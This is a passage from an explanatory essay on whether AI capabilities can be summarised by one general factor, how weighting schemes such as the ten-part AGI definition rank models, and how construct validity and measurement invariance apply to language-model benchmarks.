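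## One general ability or a profile of many

An Elo rating, a time horizon and a score on Epoch AI's capabilities index each describe an AI system with a single number. This loses little information if systems that do well on one kind of task usually do well on others. If they don't, two people can look at the same results and reasonably disagree about which system is more capable. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether a single number can summarize a person's mental abilities. That year, Charles Spearman found that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones.

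### The general factor in people

People with large vocabularies also tend to have better memories, solve spatial puzzles more easily and react faster. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The pattern is a little surprising, because someone who spends hours learning words has less time for puzzles, so skills might have traded off against one another.

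Spearman proposed that scores on different tests correlate because a general ability, now called g, contributes to every test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If two tests share only g, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations between tests.

| Pair of tests | Correlation | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reasoning | 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 |
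| Vocabulary and memory | 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 |
| Reasoning and memory | 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 |

In this made-up example, loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for reasoning and 0.6 for memory reproduce all three correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. In real results the average is 40 to 50%.

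One factor can fit most sets of three tests, so researchers need a fourth to check whether one factor is enough. If g alone links the tests, a drawing test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the others. If it correlates at 0.60 with memory, those two tests share something besides g. Psychologists often find such extra links, so the leading theory of human abilities, Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, has three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

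The general factor does not depend much on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which the general factors from different test batteries correlated at more than 0.95.

### Two explanations of the same correlations

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that explained why scores on different mental tests correlate. In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same correlations can arise without any common cause, if growth in one ability helps others grow. For example, a child with a good memory learns words faster, and knowing more words helps the child follow more explanations.

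A simplified version of their model has three abilities: memory, vocabulary and reasoning. Each person has a natural potential for each, and the three potentials are unrelated and vary equally. As the person grows up, every ability settles at its own potential plus a fifth of the level of each of the other two:

memory = memory potential + 0.2 × (vocabulary + reasoning)

The equations for vocabulary and reasoning have the same form. Solving all three shows that a person's final memory depends on the potentials for memory, vocabulary and reasoning in the proportions 4 : 1 : 1. Each pair of abilities then has a correlation of exactly 0.5, although the potentials are uncorrelated.

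If a common cause accounts for half of the variance in every ability, the abilities correlate at exactly 0.5. Abilities that reinforce one another can produce the same correlations, and factor analysis finds the same g either way, with loadings of 0.71. But if abilities reinforce one another, g only summarises them, as a price index summarises prices without causing them. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by teaching children vocabulary and checking whether their memory later improves, which should happen if the abilities reinforce one another rather than merely share a cause.

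### A general factor in AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did this with 29 language models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which a single general ability would not explain. However, 29 models is a small sample, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. The factors also correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so a general factor could underlie them.

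Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. They chose 12 tests to represent four human abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. These abilities did not separate as they do in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the best-fitting statistical model had one general factor plus a narrower one that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing.

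Most later studies also found one dominant dimension. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component explained 75% of the variance on eight Danish-language tasks, and that a set of questions including Danish citizenship tests contributed most to it. The table adds three studies from 2026: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer's paper, and Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

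| Study | Models | Tests | Factors and variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66%, plus one narrower factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One: 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One: 90% |

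These percentages are not strictly comparable. Kearns reports a share of only the variance that the tasks have in common. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. If k tests all correlate at r, this sum accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance. Five unrelated tests would therefore give 20%, and five tests with a human-like correlation of 0.5 would give 60%, both far below the 90% reported.

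### What the factor among models may reflect

Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release dates can similarly make AI benchmark scores correlate, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. After this adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, and the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor, but apparently not most of it.

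Model size is another possible explanation for the correlations between tasks. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks and found that the average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found in people, after removing the effect of the number of parameters. Kearns nevertheless calls the dominant factor a proxy for size. When he added size to the statistical model and put the scores on a different scale, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But changing the scale alone gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the new scale caused the split, even though it kept the models in the same order on every task. The choice of scale that determines whether AI ability appears to grow exponentially can also affect how general that ability appears.

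A general factor that correlates with model size could be real, because larger models may be better at most things. Size would then help to explain the factor. Even so, the factor would be better evidence about how developers build models than about a single mental capacity inside them.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. The models learned from overlapping internet text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Better training text can raise scores in history, law and chemistry together. The choice of tests matters too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the single factor it found partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

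Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the main component's share of the variance was 92% among models from the year to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among later ones. The last figure is based on only four models. Also, when models score near the top of a benchmark, their scores vary little, which can lower correlations even if abilities are as closely linked as before.

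After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations among the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as evidence of trade-offs between skills. But an average of about −0.25 is almost guaranteed because the benchmarks had nearly equal loadings. What remains of each model's scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. Only the pattern of the correlations is informative, such as the positive correlation that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

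### Combining abilities into one score

When abilities correlate strongly, most sensible weightings produce similar rankings, so the choice of weights hardly matters. The choice matters much more for systems with uneven profiles.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 62 |
| System B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

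A has the higher arithmetic mean, but B has the higher geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores' product), which penalises low scores more. B also overtakes A on a weighted arithmetic mean once the third test has more than about 42% of the weight.

The appropriate mean depends on what the score is for. In a contest that adds up points, A's strengths make up for its weakness. But if the scores are the chances of completing three independent steps of a project, A finishes 24% of its projects and B finishes 27%. Averaging the logarithms of the scores and converting back gives the geometric mean, so choosing between the two means amounts to choosing between a linear and a logarithmic scale.

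### The ten-part definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from CHC theory, weights each at 10% and lists tasks for testing them. An AI that gets full marks on every ability scores 100% and counts as AGI.

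| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more informative than the total, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting it. They warn that an AI could score 90% while unable to form lasting memories, which would severely limit it. They accept that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage had half the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32%.

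Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights a system can earn nine points for speed and still be unable to retain anything between sessions. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), CHC theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves the evaluator to decide how to weight and combine them. This objection is fair, because the theory rests on correlations among people, which give no reason to count a machine's hearing and its reasoning equally. The scheme in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so an AI with perfect reasoning and no ability to sense or move would score 50%.

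Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strengths should not cancel out severe weaknesses. On the geometric mean, GPT-5's score falls from 58% (Fourati's figure for the total) to 16%. Strictly, it should fall to zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. Using 1% would have given about 39%, so the 16% mostly reflects the size of the substitute. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over a range of stricter and more lenient means, and gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

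The published profiles stop at GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, but researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) compresses the ten abilities into two dimensions, leaving out vision and hearing.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a qualitative scheme that rates performance and generality separately. It classes a system as narrow or general and places its performance at one of five levels, from emerging to superhuman. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" at least the 90th percentile, and "virtuoso" at least the 99th. A chess program can therefore be rated superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot general but only emerging.

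The levels require only a ranking against people, which avoids the problem of units. But a general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, and counting tasks is also a way of combining scores. A system at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and very poor at the other 40% would qualify as expert. It could lose that label without changing at all if one of its weak areas were split into many smaller tasks.

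### Can all intelligences be ranked on one line?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence cannot be reduced to a single scale without arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. An entity can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others. They see no non-arbitrary way to divide up and weight these possibilities, so for any formula that gives one overall score, an equally plausible formula would give a very different one. They also point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs a single scale for its vertical axis.

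Their claim that different abilities are largely unrelated is weak for people. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that human abilities are largely separate, but an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 is hard to reconcile with his view. Language models' scores also correlate strongly, at least on the usual benchmarks. The claim is much better supported when comparing people with machines. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. We cannot use correlations among people to decide how to weigh such a profile.

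The claim about weights is easier to defend. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid human preferences by giving simpler environments more weight, but simplicity depends on a reference machine, which they had to choose. An employer can avoid arbitrary weights by basing them on the work the company needs, but another employer will need different ones. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest replacing intelligence with generality, a system's expected performance over a range of tasks. This avoids assuming a hidden trait, but somebody still has to decide how likely each task is, and those probabilities act as weights.

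*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* raises a problem for people who reject all comparisons of intelligence. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word does not distinguish among them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem because they accept that some systems are more general than others.

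### Comparisons that survive any weighting

Some systems outrank others even without an agreed formula. If one system is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, it has the higher total under any set of positive weights. Decision theorists call this dominance. If system C scores 60, 50 and 25 on the three tests above, A and B both dominate it, although the order of A and B depends on the weights. GPT-5 also dominates GPT-4 on the ten abilities, because it scores the same on three and higher on the other seven.

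Dominance also still holds after any order-preserving change to the scores, so it needs no units. However, it gives only a partial ranking and doesn't show how far apart two systems are. It becomes rare as the list of abilities grows. If two systems are equally likely to win on each of several unrelated abilities, the chance that one of them wins on all of them is 1 in 4 for three abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. Positive correlations between abilities make dominance more common, which is one reason it is easier to rank language models against each other than against people.

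A single exception breaks dominance, and a long enough list of tasks will nearly always contain one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give examples of things people cannot do, such as detecting electrical fields in water. People can still agree on a ranking if they roughly agree on the weights. For example, everyone who gives the third test less than 42% of the weight will rank A ahead of B on the weighted arithmetic mean.

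Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is close to a claim of dominance, so it can be true even if nobody can say how many times more intelligent the machine is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely as long as AI works so differently from the human brain, and they expect people to keep some advantages.

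On the ten-part scale, a well-educated adult with ten marks for every ability dominates GPT-5. This result depends on the limit of ten marks per ability. GPT-5 gets one mark for reading speed, and would get no more even if it read a thousand times as fast as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AI as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. If the scale gave credit for superhuman performance, neither the adult nor GPT-5 would dominate, and which of them scored higher overall would depend on how the abilities were weighted.

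## Construct validity and how it is tested

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten out of ten for mathematics and seven for reasoning about new problems. These scores describe the model's abilities only if the tests measure mathematics and reasoning rather than, say, how many of the questions were in its training data. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of a construct. Psychologists have debated what this requires since the 1950s, and AI researchers have recently begun to borrow their methods.

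### Three accounts of validity

A puzzle with wooden blocks is a good enough test for job applicants if the scores predict how well they do the job. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to validate a test of a construct such as anxiety or intelligence, which has no such outcome to check against. They proposed checking whether the scores fit a theory of the construct, which predicts what should and should not be related to it. They called these expected relations a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

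In one of their examples, students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much they sweat when they learn that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety is the better explanation if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45) and with how badly they work after painful electric shocks (0.55), but not with their social class or career aims.

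In construct validation, no single observation is the final standard for judging a test. Schools first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would accept a child's IQ score of 135 even if three teachers complained that the child was stupid.

Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that Samuel Messick and Michael Kane both apply validity to a proposed interpretation and use of test scores, rather than to the test itself. A law exam, for example, could support the claim that someone knows the law but not the claim that they would be a good judge. Kane asks the claimant to set out and support every step from score to conclusion, with more evidence for more ambitious claims. Strong evidence for one step does not make up for a weak step elsewhere. Messick also counted the consequences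 of using a test as part of the evidence.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that validity theory had become too complicated. It proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. A barometer reading often falls before a storm, but the storm doesn't cause the fall, so a barometer measures air pressure and not storms, however high the correlation. On this account, validity is a fact about the test, so a test could be valid even if nobody had any evidence that it was.

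### One reasoning benchmark under each account

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics word problems, such as working out a shop's takings from its prices and sales. Its designers presented it in 2021 as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Suppose somebody claims that models with higher GSM8K scores reason better.

Under Cronbach and Meehl's account, a researcher who wants to measure reasoning with GSM8K first needs a theory of reasoning. According to the CHC theory of human abilities, reasoning is used in several kinds of task, including continuing sequences and drawing logical conclusions, and people who reason well tend to have good working memories. GSM8K contains only school word problems, so it could at most be one part of a reasoning test. The researcher would also have to test models on the other parts, then check that the scores correlate with one another and with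 working memory.

Under Messick and Kane's account, the claim becomes a series of steps:

1. The marking program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.
2. The model would do about as well on new problems of the same kind.
3. The skill carries over to other reasoning, such as planning a delivery route.
4. The model reasons well enough for the proposed use, such as checking a company's invoices.

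Steps 1 and 2 are enough to support the claim that the model can solve school word problems. The claim about reasoning also requires step 3, and a company that wants to buy the model needs step 4.

Borsboom and colleagues would ask whether models have a property we can call reasoning ability, and whether differences in that property cause the differences in scores. Answering these questions probably requires research on what happens inside the models.

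The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same results. If larger models had memorised more of the answers to every published test, their scores on word problems, logic and working memory would rise together, as the theory of reasoning predicts. On Borsboom's account, the benchmark would be invalid because memorised answers cause the high scores. On Kane's, the fault would probably show up at step 2, when the models faced new problems. The network of correlations would reveal it only if the theory also made a prediction that memorisation would falsify, such as that changing the names in a problem makes no difference. Kearns cites several studies in which trivial changes like this altered models' scores considerably.

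### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers who test language models should still prefer Cronbach and Meehl's account because Borsboom's conditions demand too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than merely behave as though it did. Researchers who study the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris. A strict follower of Borsboom could therefore conclude that nobody should talk about measuring reasoning in AI. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

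The objection to Messick and Kane is that they say a lot about what follows from a score but little about what the score is supposed to measure. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them. Freiesleben thinks researchers should first settle the meaning of a word as contested as "reasoning".

Borsboom objected that few psychological terms, if any, can be unambiguously identified by their place in a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks were sparse because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to run another benchmark on the same model.

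This is a good argument for writing down a theory before building a benchmark. It is weaker support for the claim that a benchmark which fits the theory measures reasoning, since memorised answers could fit it too. Freiesleben accepts that agreement between theory and data falls short of Borsboom's standard, but points out that if reasoning does cause the scores, the correlations the theory predicts should appear. If they don't, that is evidence against the claim that reasoning causes the scores.

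It is harder to know what to do when the correlations differ from what the theory predicts. Some studies have found models that reason very well but have poor working memories, which conflicts with CHC theory. Either the benchmarks are bad or the theory, which psychologists developed for people, doesn't fit machines. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only begun to validate them. If researchers instead change the theory so that reasoning relates to other abilities differently in machines than in people, "reasoning" no longer means quite the same thing in both, which raises the problem of measurement invariance.

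### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can collect four main kinds of evidence, whichever account they prefer. One is content coverage, which means that the questions are a fair sample of the test's subject. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its designers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark made from its questions can't show how well a model handles harder arithmetic.

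Two more kinds of evidence come from correlations. Tests of the same construct should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once by measuring several constructs with several methods. The table does this for four imaginary benchmarks. Two test reasoning and two test knowledge, with one multiple-choice test and one written-answer test in each pair. The last three columns give the correlations that researchers might find across a large group of models.

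| Pair of benchmarks | If the construct matters most | If the format matters most | If one ability explains everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (choice) and reasoning (written) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Knowledge (choice) and knowledge (written) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning (choice) and knowledge (choice) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning (written) and knowledge (written) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
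| Reasoning (choice) and knowledge (written) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning (written) and knowledge (choice) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after only if the results look like the column headed "If the construct matters most". If the format matters most, the two multiple-choice tests largely measure skill at multiple choice. If one ability explains everything, the two reasoning tests agree very well, but they agree just as well with the knowledge tests, so a researcher who looked only at the 0.81 would wrongly conclude that the reasoning tests measure reasoning specifically.

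An expected correlation can also be too strong. Older children should do better than younger ones on an intelligence test, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust a question whose results correlated at 0.95 with age, because it would measure little besides age.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from testing whether scores predict outcomes outside the test. If a company chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, someone should check whether models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms.

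### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often designers of language-model benchmarks provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to help cut these to 522, after comparing its choices with human ones on a sample of 50. Twenty-nine specialists then read the papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

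| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested | 47.8% |
| Papers that offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that compare results with other benchmarks for similar things | 35.2% |
| Papers that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

About 97 benchmarks had no definition of what they measured, about 166 had a contested one, and the remaining 41% or so had a widely agreed one. Contested definitions were common for abstract qualities such as harmlessness. Fewer than one benchmark in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the papers, the designers used only questions that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they did so in part.

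The 16% figure matters because small differences in scores may be luck. If two models score 80% and 84% on separate random samples of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 percentage points, so the second model may well be no better than the first. A test must rank models reliably to be a valid way of ranking them, whatever it is meant to measure.

These percentages are approximate. When two specialists read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark may also be good even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychology has a similar problem, because few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and the validity of many popular tests for people is unknown.

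### Testing 56 benchmarks against one another

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergence and separation in benchmark results instead of reading what the designers had written. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias and refusal. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. This method uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't assume equal units.

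They dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four hardly separated the best models from the middling ones, and four gave unreliable rankings because of how models had to format their answers. The instructions for one of these last four were to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route. 47 models scored zero on all 52.

Among the 48 remaining benchmarks, those for the same capability generally agreed. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. To check this, Desai and colleagues predicted individual answers for each pair of benchmarks, first from a single ability per model and then from two abilities per model, one for each benchmark. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

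| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from using separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark differed no more than two reasoning benchmarks did. The last row shows that the method can detect a real difference. Models that do well on refusal benchmarks, which reward turning down harmful requests, tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise turning down harmless ones.

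We would expect this result from the strong general factor that most studies of AI models have found, which Desai and colleagues did not remove before comparing benchmarks. The result could mean that reasoning benchmarks are poor tests of reasoning. It could also mean that the benchmarks test reasoning well, but developers improve reasoning and knowledge together, so models that are better at one are usually better at the other. We can't distinguish these explanations using correlations among existing models. A researcher could try to do so by training a model on new facts alone and checking whether only its knowledge scores rise.

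Safety benchmarks agreed with each other much less, and for refusal and bias some correlations were negative. Low agreement alone doesn't make these benchmarks bad. Doctors score a newborn's condition by adding up five signs, and the score is useful even though the signs need not correlate. Bias may similarly consist of several separate problems.

However, accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ seems to reflect reasoning more than bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report this score as their only bias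 result when they release a model, so a model that reasons better could be mistaken for a less biased one.

Desai and colleagues also compared how construct and format influence agreement between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a construct (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped formats only by whether an AI model was the judge, sharing a construct did not predict higher agreement. However, nearly all the refusal benchmarks used an AI judge and none of the reasoning benchmarks did, so the effects of construct and format are hard to separate. The clearest evidence for an effect of format is the one multiple-choice refusal benchmark, whose ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests.

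### Separating capability from size

A benchmark meant to measure an ability can also measure a model's size. To address this, Kearns's thesis, whose factor results depended partly on the choice of scale, proposes a statistical model in which size influences a few underlying capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each task has its own error term. Ordinary factor analysis ignores size, and principal component analysis, which computer scientists usually prefer, doesn't account for errors specific to one task, such as those caused by confusing instructions.

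If the capabilities are real, they should help predict results on a task that wasn't used to estimate them. Kearns left out each of the 19 reasoning tasks in turn and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of models that did worst on the omitted task to learn how those capabilities related to scores on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Method | Average error on the weaker 80% | Average error on the top 20% |
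|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Kearns's model | 0.86 | 1.16 |

On the top models, Kearns's model had the lowest average error and beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap between the two methods' average errors comes from a single task. All three methods did worse on the top models than on the models they had learned from. The thesis offers a sensible way to separate size from capability, but so far only weak evidence that it predicts better.

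### When two tests of validity disagree

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments or handling a bank's customers. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether these economic benchmarks measure anything that academic tests miss. It used data from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, which had results for 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The main tests used only the 96 configurations with results on all twelve. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

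In a structural test that adjusted for release dates, the economic benchmarks did not share a factor of their own. The standard rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than a factor from random data would, and only the general factor did. Before the adjustment, the next factor accounted for 0.91 times the variance of a single benchmark, compared with 1.57 times for random data.

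In a predictive test, each economic benchmark's scores were predicted from the other eleven. The average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically reliable improvement. The three factors did better with the linear methods that fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately.

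Zhu concludes that the two tests disagree and that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which test it passed. But the tests disagree less than this suggests, because they measure different things. The predictive test shows that one number leaves out some information about the twelve benchmarks. It doesn't show that this information is about economic work, since three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than one did. And when Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Zhu did not try the harder test of holding out all four. Neither test compared scores with real work, so a buyer still doesn't know whether the economic benchmarks predict performance in real work.

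### Is prediction enough?

Some testers would say that all that matters is whether a test predicts outcomes. The test publisher Hogan Assessments argues that nobody has found anything in the brain that corresponds to the many traits psychologists have proposed, so nobody can check whether a test measures one. If the purpose of a test is to predict outcomes, a test of sales ability is valid when it predicts sales. The psychologist Anne Anastasi similarly called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the outcome testers check it against.

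For many decisions this is right. Reynolds describes a law firm that wants AI to draft research memos, which its lawyers will review. The firm can run the system on a sample of its own requests and count the mistakes in the finished memos. It doesn't need to know whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general, and it would learn less from a high benchmark score than from its own count.

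The firm has a problem when it replaces the system or wants to use it for something else. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a counsellor often has to predict how someone will behave in a new situation without knowing how that behaviour correlates with the test. AI developers release new systems every few months, so their customers constantly face this problem.

Reynolds shows how sound correlations can mislead a buyer. Suppose that higher benchmark scores go with fewer mistakes in draft memos, and that lawyers catch most of the mistakes in drafts. It seems to follow that the system with the higher score will produce better finished memos. With these invented figures, it doesn't:

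| System | Mistakes in 100 drafts | Share that lawyers catch | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower benchmark score | 20 | 95% | 1 |
| Higher benchmark score | 10 | 40% | 6 |

The weaker system mostly invents court cases, which lawyers notice when they check the citations, while the stronger one mostly leaves out important cases, which lawyers can't tell from the page. Lawyers catch 77% of mistakes across both systems, and applying that average to each would give about five remaining mistakes from the weaker system and two from the stronger. To foresee that the stronger system leaves more uncaught mistakes, the firm needs an idea of what kind of mistakes each system makes and why, which a correlation between scores and numbers of mistakes doesn't provide.

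Kearns's results suggest the same, since relations learned from weaker models predicted the best models less accurately. More data of the same kind may not help. A high score on legal questions that come with all the relevant texts could equally mean that a model is good at legal reasoning or that it recognises familiar types of question. Reynolds notes that a thousand more such questions might not show which explanation is correct. A task that requires the model to find the current law itself could, but researchers need a theory of legal reasoning to think of setting it.

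A theory can also be wrong about new systems, particularly if psychologists based it on people. Researchers who can easily observe the outcome itself should do so, and repeat the check whenever the system changes. But they can't do this before a system exists, or when the outcome is too dangerous to wait for. They also can't directly check a claim that AI is more intelligent than people, because that claim covers tasks that nobody has set yet.

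## When one test measures different things in people and machines

Claims that AI has overtaken people usually rest on a test that both have taken. If a language model scores 130 on an IQ test, this shows that it is more intelligent than the average person, who scores 100, only if the test relates to intelligence in the same way in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they have long checked for it when they move a test from one group of people to another, such as from one country to another.

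### The equation behind a comparison

The simplest model of a test score is

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is the test-taker's level of whatever the test is supposed to measure. The loading is the number of points that each extra unit of the trait adds, and the intercept is the score we would expect at a trait level of zero. Error covers luck and averages out to nothing. (If we measure both the score and the trait in standard deviations, the loading is a correlation, as in the earlier discussion of the general factor.)

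| | Expected score | Trait level behind a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 + 10 × trait | 4 |
| Machines | 50 + 10 × trait | 1 |

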